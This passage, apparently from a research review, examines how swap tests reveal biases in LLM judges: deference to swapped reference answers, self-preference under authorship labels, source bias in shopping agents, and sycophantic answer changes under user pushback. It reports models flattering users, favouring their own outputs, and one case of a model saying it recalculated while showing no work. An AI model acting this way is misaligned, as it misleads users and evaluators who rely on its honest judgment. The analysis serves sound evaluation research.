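Thinking before answering reduced the gap for Qwen-3-30B from 49.3 to 13.8 points. For Qwen-3-4B, the gap only fell from 44.3 to 40.0 points, but the type of error changed. The non-thinking version rejected most of the answers that matched the swapped reference. The thinking version accepted nearly all of them, but it also accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The thinking and non-thinking versions are separate releases, so other differences in training may have contributed to these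 results.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the weakness persists as models become more capable, and call it a "fundamental limitation" of current judges. Their results support this only for increases in size, and only in models that don't think before judging. On the same test, the gap grew from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57.6 for the 72-billion-parameter version, and shrank slightly from 48.0 for Llama-3.1-8B to 41.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. But the thinking version of Qwen-3 improved greatly with size. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a gap of at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either random or plausible swaps, so at least one leading model had largely overcome the problem by then.

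### Whether knowledge causes the errors

Judges might do badly with swapped references for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as clumsy wording in the generated answers. Lee and colleagues therefore included a control in which the judge believed the swapped reference. They asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used its answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap almost vanished. Judges can evidently grade against a swapped reference, so the swap itself doesn't explain the large gaps.

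The control is less conclusive about how strongly beliefs override references. In these items, the *original* reference contradicts the judge's belief. If judges always followed their beliefs, accuracy would drop with the original references and the gap would become negative. The gap stayed near zero, possibly because the judges held weak beliefs about questions they had got "wrong", or because both answers were defensible. For example, one original reference was "separationism", while GPT-4o had answered "secularism". A stricter control would use only questions on which the judge is confidently mistaken.

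Other results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the gap. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names in the references with the names of either very famous or obscure people, measured by Wikipedia page views. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge with a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson can confidently rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but it may be less confident about an obscure person. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, where a judge's stored knowledge is less reliable.

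Researchers studied conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given before they turned to judges. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2022), which showed that question-answering models differ in how much they rely on each. The form of the question can also matter. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B texts that placed famous buildings in the wrong country. The model answered from memory 2% of the time when the question named the building, but 83% of the time when it showed a picture instead. For Gemma-3-27B, the two rates were almost the same.

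### Absurd and plausible references

Random swaps can produce absurd references. One swapped reference names Bing Russell as a character in *The Jungle Book*, and another says the University of California has 126 campuses instead of 10. A judge could reasonably take either for a data error. Lee and colleagues suggest that SciQ produced the largest gaps because models know scientific facts well. The swaps may also have been stranger in SciQ, because the researchers replaced people with people and countries with countries, but many science answers, such as "volcanoes", don't fit categories like these.

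For a fairer test, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to write plausible false answers. In one, Iceland is made up of a series of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". On SciQ, using these references reduced the gap from 48.7 to 22.0 points for GPT-4o and from 59.8 to 13.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference, compared with 14.0% when the false reference was random. Much of the original effect therefore depended on how absurd the references were, but a substantial gap remained for GPT-4o.

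Plausible false answers are harder to reject even when the reference is correct. On SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted 53.5% of them when given the correct reference. Its accuracy was 73.2% with the original references and 64.0% with the swapped ones, while GPT-4o scored 99.1% and 77.1%. Llama's gap of 9.2 points was less than half of GPT-4o's, so ranking the judges by gap alone would put Llama first, even though it was less accurate with both sets of references.

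### Prompts that enforce the reference

The standard prompt in these experiments tells the judge to compare the answer with a "gold target", but not what to do if the target looks false. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. These are the gaps on SciQ, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
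| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction not to let outside knowledge override the reference is the most informative change, because it leaves no doubt about what the judge should do. Even with that instruction, closing the gap on random swaps would still have required changing a third of GPT-4o's verdicts.

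Written reasoning helped when the reference was plausible but hurt when it was absurd. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with randomly swapped references in which GPT-4o had been right under the standard prompt and wrong after reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to override the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the matching candidate was therefore wrong. GPT-5 and the larger thinking Qwen model did much better, so training a model to reason may have a different effect from asking an older model to explain itself.

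### Judges that follow a wrong reference too readily

In other experiments, judges had the opposite problem and followed wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues edited human-written solutions to maths, reasoning and finance questions so that they kept their style but reached a wrong answer. On questions the judges could answer themselves, their agreement with human graders fell from a kappa of 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question lowered it only to 0.47. Judges sometimes spotted the error and overruled the reference, but mostly they marked correct responses as wrong.

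These results probably differ from Lee and colleagues' because of the references. A full solution with one subtle mistake is more convincing than the wrong actor's name as the answer to a question about *The Jungle Book*, and a judge is less likely to be certain of a calculation than of a well-known fact.

Judges follow references most readily when they have no relevant knowledge of their own. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as a vehicle ID in a car-rental request. The judges received a note naming the correct value, which the researchers replaced with a wrong one. On two benchmarks with mistakes made by real models, four judges became 15 to 57 percentage points less likely to accept the correct value and 20 to 58 points more likely to accept the wrong one. On a third benchmark,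 where the researchers had generated the wrong values by rule, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points. The judges had accepted few of these values before the replacement, which suggests that the values were less plausible.

In another test, Ma and colleagues hid the text containing the correct value and left a wrong value visible. The judges scored the correct value above the visible wrong one in 27% to 40% of comparisons. A judge that merely lacked information should have done so in about 50% of them.

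*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a recording with an incorrect label, which they were supposed to ignore and go by the sound. When the label came before the question, GPT-Audio repeated it 95% of the time when judging emotion but only 12% when identifying the language. From the recordings alone, it had identified 99% of the languages but only 29% of the emotions, so relying on a label for emotion was not unreasonable.

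However, a judge that can identify the right answer on its own may still follow a wrong label. Audio-Flamingo-3 also identified 99% of the languages unaided, but it repeated a wrong language label 89% of the time when the grading instructions included that label as a hint.

### When a judge should defer

A judge told to grade by the answer key should follow it, so that the benchmark's owner can update an outdated answer, or use invented facts, without retraining the judge. But people who read the scores usually want to know how many answers are true, and a judge that follows the key carries any errors in it into the scores.

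*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which a software bug labelled contracts as compliant even when a human reviewer had written that they broke the rules. When an AI agent correctly pointed out that one contract lacked required tax clauses, the judge followed the label and counted the agent's answer as a mistake.

Wrong references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps in mathematical reasoning.

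Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 5% of its reference answers are wrong. The judge can answer 90% of the questions correctly without the references, and its errors are independent of the errors in the references.

| | Judge's own answer is right | Judge's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is right | 855 | 95 |
| Reference is wrong | 45 | 5 |

A judge that always follows the reference grades against a wrong answer on 50 questions, compared with 100 for a judge that always follows its own knowledge. Exactly one of the two is right on 140 questions, and the reference is right on 95 of those, or 68%. So even a judge that knows 90% of the answers should normally defer to the reference.

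Agreement among several models is not a strong reason to overrule an answer key either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for cybersecurity questions on which at least half the tested models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated check of 998 of these questions against outside sources found that the key was right on 65.4% and wrong on 23.8%. For the rest, the result was uncertain or both the key and the models' answer were wrong.

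A judge can do better if its confidence indicates when its own answer is reliable. Suppose it has high confidence in its answer on 800 of the 1,000 questions and is right on 792 of those. About 40 of the 800 references are wrong. If the judge uses its own answer on these 800 questions and the reference on the other 200, it grades against a wrong answer on 8 of the first group and about 10 of the second, or 18 in total instead of 50. When the errors are independent, the judge should use its own answer whenever that answer is less likely to be wrong than the reference, and the same reasoning can justify keeping a prior.

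Under this rule, a judge that grades for truth should overrule "Bing Russell" and then accept "Shere Khan". GPT-4o usually rejected both kinds of answer on SciQ. Neither rule justifies this, because GPT-4o applied the reference to one candidate and its own knowledge to the other.

If a judge silently overrules the reference, its scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which questions it graded by its own standard. A judge could instead grade by the reference and separately flag the references it is sure are wrong. In the example, it would flag about 48 questions, and a person who checked them would find about 40 of the 50 bad references. This works less well if the same kind of model wrote the references and judges the answers, because the judge may share a mistake in the reference and so not flag it.

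When answers are graded against references, acceptances are more reliable than rejections. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers this way led to 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete. Another 26 answers had reference-based labels that marked them wrong, but human annotators judged them correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these 26 answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

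The risk is greater when a task has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The reference did help on questions with a single answer. A summary, however, can leave out something in the reference, or include something the reference omits, without containing an error.

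## Reversed authorship labels

An author's name should not affect a judge's verdict on the writing, unlike a reference answer, which the judge may have to follow. Swapping names is therefore an invariance test, and any change in the verdict beyond random variation is an error.

### Separating the name from the writing

When an LLM judge favours text from its own model, it may be responding to the style or to the model's name on the label. Correct labels can't separate the two, because each name always appears with the same style. If an experimenter swaps the names and leaves the texts unchanged, the preference should move to the other text only if it depends on the name.

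In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used such a swap to compare people with models. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two passages better fitted each style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

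| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Human and AI labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The models' log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage rose from −0.86 with correct labels to 0.58 with reversed ones. Half the difference, 0.72, is the effect of the labels, and half the sum, −0.14, is the effect of the texts. The same calculation for people gives 0.28 for the labels and 0.19 for the texts. The text effects imply that, without labels, models would choose GPT-4's passage 47% of the time and people 55%, which is close to the actual rates. The effect of the texts looks small partly because preferences for GPT-4 in some styles cancel preferences for Queneau in others.

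One of the styles forbids the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. The English translation of Queneau's passage follows it, while GPT-4's passage breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's passage in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 under the correct one.

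The models shifted about as much when the labels were "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" as when the labels named Queneau, which suggests that his fame did not cause the shift. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that people and LLM judges both trust content more when it is labelled as human-written. However, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias people more than models when the task is to judge fallacies.

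### Exchanging the names of models

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on blog posts written by the three models. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, 30 in total. The models then voted for the best post under each title. They saw the posts with no names, with the correct names, and with two false arrangements of the names. Across the three named versions, each model's posts carried each name once.

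The largest fall came when Claude judged its own posts.

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54.15% |
| Gemini | 18.48% |

Claude's posts lost only about six points under ChatGPT's name, so their fall to 18.48% under "Gemini" has more to do with that name than with the loss of Claude's. Gemini also avoided its own name, giving its own posts 45.3% of its votes when no names were shown, 11.32% under "Gemini" and 51.35% under "Claude". Claude also seems to prefer its own writing, since its posts received 44% of its votes averaged over the three names, compared with the third expected from an indifferent judge.

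The effect of one name is harder to measure than these figures suggest. All three names changed at once, so when Claude's posts were labeled as Gemini's, ChatGPT's were labeled as Claude's and probably drew votes away. With ten titles, a share such as 18.48% is possible only if the judge voted repeatedly on the same posts, and repeating votes doesn't test whether the result would hold for other titles. Saraf and colleagues give no margins of error. They found that quality ratings moved by at most 12 percentage points, but a small change in a rating can decide a vote between two posts of similar quality, so the bias looks larger in votes than in ratings.

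In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) separately measured how much newer models favour their own developer's writing and how much they favour its name. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 texts, and one model from each developer marked them out of 10. Popov put the names in filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". The first column of figures shows how much higher each judge marked its own developer's unnamed texts than its general severity and the other judges' marks would predict. The second shows how much higher it marked those texts when the filename contained its own developer's name rather than a rival's.

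| Judge | Own developer's writing | Own developer's name | AI names compared with human names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

Where these judges favoured their own side, the preference came mostly from the writing itself. The author's name on the text had a small effect, which for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

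Popov also ran the test on four texts written without AI, with 152 repetitions for each filename. On average, a judge's own name changed the mark it gave by between −0.10 and +0.05 points, but the effect on individual texts could be much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. The exam answer result also depended on how the judge received the text. In a smaller check, adding Claude's name to a file with no name raised the mark by 0.69 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened an uploaded file.

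The same problem affects tests of bias against nationalities. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements, and the ratings were lower when the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China. In Popov's test, replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" lowered the average mark by 0.05 at most, but for Gemini 4 Argon the effect ranged from −0.35 on one document to +0.24 on another.

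### "Your own" and "another model's"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the reputations attached to names such as "Gemini" by telling a judge only that it was looking at its "own selection" or one by "another language model". They also removed writing style as a cue by having models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same ten models then rated the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

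Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Much of this came from real differences in quality. For example, Kimi K2.6 favoured its own sets the most, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each rated quality on two neighbouring scores.

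For the label test, they made 40 pairs of sets for each judge, matching one of its own with one by another model that it had scored almost equally. Each judge rated every set in its pairs three times under each label, for 4,800 ratings in total. The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", while the set's real origin made no significant difference. The table shows how far each judge's scores moved from those it gave without labels.

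| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

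All ten judges scored sets higher when they were labeled "your own" than when they had the other label. Six judges raised scores under "your own" and lowered them under the other label. Only the increase was reliable for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels.

The gap between the two labels is more trustworthy than the split into rewards and penalties, which uses the unlabelled scores as a baseline. The labelled prompts also included a statement that a model had chosen the set as the most useful for writing a story, which the unlabelled prompts did not. Chae and colleagues also picked pairs by their unlabelled scores, so a second round of scores might have drifted even without a label. A third label that gave no hint of the author would be a better baseline.

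The researchers repeated the test on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the researchers formed 85 pairs that had scored similarly without labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The label lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The overall effect was much smaller than in the story task, and since feasibility fell, the judges did not simply give higher marks to everything labelled as their own.

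### Reasons that change with the label

A biased judge may still give convincing reasons. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models choose between a passage by Queneau and one by an AI model, and explain each choice. They compared 5,846 pairs of verdicts in which the same judge saw the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with reversed labels. The judge chose a different text in 32.5% of pairs.

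Some of those changes would probably have happened without a reversal, since models in the first experiment did not always repeat their own choices. But random changes would favour each label about equally often. When a judge's argument switched to favour the other text, that text had the human label in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the criterion. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when they were correctly labelled and called them excessive when they were labelled as AI-written. The judges chose before giving reasons, so the reasons may only justify the choice.

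### Five label conditions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges do better when they write down their evidence first. Their five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main test, each judge compared two summaries of a document, both by the same language model. The summaries were so similar that two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. There were five conditions:

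- **No label:** the judge sees only the summaries.
- **True:** summary 1 carries the label "LLM", and summary 2 carries a label for older, traditional methods.
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that give no information about quality.
- **True revealed after flipped:** the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then learns the true ones and can revise it.

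Because one model wrote both summaries, "true" is only a name for the first arrangement.

Tapwal and colleagues measure the effect of labels with an anchoring score. They compare a judge's verdicts with labels to its verdicts without them, and add up the increases in votes for summary 1, votes for summary 2 and ties. The score is the share of this total that went to the summary the labels are supposed to favour, which is summary 1 under true labels and summary 2 under flipped ones. A judge that followed the labels would score close to 1 under both.

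Judges that gave a verdict directly scored 1.00 under true labels and about 0 under flipped ones. The raw counts of how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons suggest why.

| Judge | No label | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
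| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

All five judges favoured summary 1 under both true and flipped labels, and three gave exactly the same counts in both conditions. This pattern would occur if the judges preferred the first slot only when the prompt contained labels. Mistral-7B's votes for summary 1 rose by 450 in both conditions. The whole increase counts as following the label when labels are true, which gives a score of 1.00, and as going against it when they are flipped, which gives 0.

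On this reading, the best evidence that the labels' content mattered is that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B chose summary 1 less often after the flip, by 200 and 100 choices respectively. The slot doesn't explain all the results, since Qwen2.5-7B mostly chose summary 2 when the summaries carried placebo badges.

The same counts may instead show very strong label-following, if "summary 1" means whichever summary carried the "LLM" label. The score of 0 would then come from counting the wrong side. This reading fits the paper's statements that the order of the summaries was random and, in the appendix, that judges kept favouring the side the label indicated. But the prompt asks for a verdict by summary number, which fits the slot explanation better. The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. One table reports that flipped labels moved Gemma-2-9B's verdicts 24 points towards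 summary 2, while the counts show a move of 26 points towards summary 1. Only a record of the labels and positions in each trial could show which reading is right.

The anchoring score also ignores the size of the shift. With the evidence-first prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's votes under true labels rose by 10 for summary 1 and by 3 for summary 2, out of 1,000 comparisons, giving a score of 0.77. If only one verdict had moved, to summary 1, the score would have been 1.00, the same as for Mistral-7B's shift of 450. Tapwal and colleagues also report the shift itself, which is the safer figure to use.

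### Evidence before the verdict

In the evidence-first method, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text that supports each note. It then scores each criterion from these notes alone, which it may not edit, and the total score determines the verdict.

With this method, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels and in 82% to 93% with true, flipped or placebo labels. The few remaining votes split almost evenly. A prompt that only listed the four criteria did much worse. Ties fell from at least 71% without labels to at most 22% with true labels, and most of the lost ties became votes for summary 1.

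When the judges received the true labels after a verdict under flipped ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts and 76% to 82% of those that used the criteria, but only 5% to 22% of their evidence-first verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues treat these revisions as a sign of anchoring on labels, but a correction can also look like a request to reconsider, as a user's opinion can. Mistral-7B gave identical counts under true and flipped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction. If the slot explanation is right, the correction itself caused those changes. Asking the judge to reconsider without correcting the labels would test this.

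A tie was usually the right answer in these comparisons, so a judge that always declared a tie would have looked better than any real judge. Showing that the evidence-first method preserves good judgment would require pairs that clearly differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues compared LLM summaries with summaries made of extracted sentences, and the judges chose the LLM's at least 97% of the time, but the paper gives no separate figures for the evidence-first method. When the author's name is irrelevant, hiding it is simpler than using that method.

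### A source label against a better item

An AI agent that shops or books hotels for a user normally sees which website each result comes from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied how this information affects the choices of 12 models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They first identified which websites each model favored or disfavored by comparing how often it chose each site's results among those that met the same requirements. They rotated the order of the results so that position could not explain the differences.

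They then took pairs where one item met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. The table gives the median across models and types of search.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

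The contrast between 68% and 2% comes from real search results rather than a label swap, so items from a preferred website may have had other advantages. The researchers also used the same runs to decide which websites each model preferred, so part of the contrast comes from that classification.

In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped the websites shown as their sources, keeping the titles and descriptions fixed. Every model was more likely to choose an item when it was shown with a preferred source, in every type of search. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. The label therefore affects the choice, but to measure how often it outweighs a real difference in quality, the researchers would have to swap the sources on the unequal pairs.

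Relying on the source can be reasonable when a description leaves something out. Some agents chose a product from a preferred shop on the grounds that the shop is usually cheap, although the description gave no price. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, five models chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but still chose it in 59% to 94% of cases. Telling the models that the source had nothing to do with the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points.

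## Reversed user opinions in studies of sycophancy

Calling a model sycophantic for agreeing with its user implies that it would have answered differently if the user had held the opposite view. One conversation can't test this, so researchers reverse the user's opinion, normally as an invariance test, which checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Reversing only the opinion

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) turned this definition into a score. Some of their prompts come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For a post about sharing too many wedding photos, the researchers added "I'm certain OP [the original poster] is the asshole" to one copy of the prompt and "I'm certain OP is not the asshole" to the other. The model had to reply with only its verdict.

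The score compares how often a model gives one chosen verdict, the reference answer, under each of the two opinions. For the Reddit posts, the reference answer is that the poster was in the wrong.

S = log₁₀[(P(reference answer when the user favours it) + τ) / (P(reference answer when the user opposes it) + τ)]

τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the opinion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gives the reference answer ten times as often when the user favours it. A negative score means that the model moves away from the user's view.

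Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. In one dataset, the model has to choose the better of two responses, which is an ordinary task for an LLM judge.

| Task | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit conflicts | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
| Choosing the better response | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
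| Contested yes/no questions | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

Scores generally rose with the user's stated certainty, and commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between responses, its score was 1.83 after a command to consider that the answer was certainly A, but only 0.02 after a question suggesting the same. Part of the effect of commands may be obedience to an instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed the invariance test, but in the opposite direction. Its average on the contested questions fell to −0.35 when the user sounded certain, so it gave the reference answer less than half as often when the user favoured it.

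The largest scores need careful interpretation because they can depend heavily on τ. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition of the response-choosing task. With 500 prompts, a score that high is possible only if the model chose response A about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. If it had chosen A just once when the user opposed it, the score would have been 2.67, so the size of τ accounts for more than half of the reported score.

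The score also depends on which answer is the reference. Suppose a model outputs "wrong" as its verdict on the poster 90% of the time when the user favours that verdict and 60% when the user opposes it, which gives a score of 0.18. If "not wrong" is the reference, the rates become 40% and 10%, and the score rises to 0.60. Half the difference in log-odds is 0.90 either way, so the simple model of prior and labels gives a more stable measure.

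### One dispute told from both sides

Another kind of test changes which party to a dispute is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same moral conflict from the perspective of the person at fault and from that of the person wronged. A consistent model should not clear both, but on average the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

Here the user doesn't have to state an opinion, because people who describe their own quarrels usually hope to hear that they were right. But a retelling from the other side may also leave out different facts or describe the same act more or less kindly, so a model can reasonably judge the two accounts differently. A stricter test would use one neutral account of the conflict and change only the sentence saying which party the user is.

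### The same answer with and without pushback

Many studies have the user object after a model answers, then report how often the answer changes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show why this flip rate is hard to interpret. Their method, SycoLens, replays a conversation in which the model has already committed to an answer, once with a line of pushback and once without it, keeping everything else identical. The effect of the pushback is the share of answers that change with the line minus the share that change without it.

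The subtraction matters most for models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed up to 26% of its answers on the hardest arithmetic problems without any pressure.

Huang and Zhang asked eleven frontier models to judge 240 short moral stories "wrong" or "acceptable", then pushed back on their answers. Some lines of pushback stated the opposite verdict, while others challenged the answer without stating a verdict. The table shows the effects of one line of each kind, in percentage points.

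| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was [the opposite verdict]" | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A benchmark that used only the opposing opinion would rank GPT-5 mini as far more sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one that used only the challenge would reverse that order. Across ten of the models, the average correlation was 0.82 between rankings from three differently worded opinions and 0.88 between rankings from three polite challenges. The average correlation between an opinion ranking and a challenge ranking was −0.01.

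The reply format also affects the comparison. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the two kinds of ranking agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.34 or 0.65 depending on how they counted the answers. Part of this agreement came from a general shift towards "no" under pressure.

Neither of the two lines in the table had a measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study too late for the ranking comparison, changed only 2 of 24,000 answers in the main test.

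Arithmetic problems with known answers show whether a model that changes its answer is correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer, which a flip rate alone can hide. The models had to follow a calculation through many rounds and say whether the result was above or below a threshold. Under pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the numbers again. The opposing opinion made it abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

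In one case, Haiku correctly answered that the result was below 93.5, although it had calculated 93 instead of the true value, 87. After the user disagreed, Haiku said it was recalculating carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new result of 94, just above the threshold. A flip rate would not distinguish this from a genuine correction by Sonnet.

### Wording that changes two things at once

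Even a comparison between two kinds of pushback can mislead if the prompts differ in some other way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that had reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than after it. In the two mildest versions of SycEval's prompts, the early objection named a particular answer, while the late one only said that the model was wrong.

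Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection in which the user names an answer. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the one the user supported.

| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 points | −33.1 points |
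| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 points | +20.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 points | +5.7 points (not significant) |

SycEval's timing effect reversed for two of the three models when naming was held constant. The tests used small open models, while the original result came from commercial models, so they can't show how much of that result was due to naming.

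Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the naming effect either. A model told only that it is wrong has to guess which other answer the user means. Also, when the model's first answer was wrong, the user named the correct one. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-4B had first answered correctly, it gave in no more often when the user named a wrong answer (1.0%) than when the user named none (2.0%). Its whole naming effect came from accepting correct suggestions.

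The second confound is the position of the instruction that tells a model how to format its reply. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving this instruction from the user's objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in to the objection 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The decrease for Qwen3-4B was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two models was. The instruction's wording also changed slightly when it moved. In a test with identical wording and free-form answers, the move made Llama-3.1-8B give in 5.1 points less often and had no meaningful effect on Qwen3-4B.

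Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models roughly 42,000 factual questions and presented correct and incorrect user opinions in 21 ways. The wording with the strongest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, it lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next strongest attributed the answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

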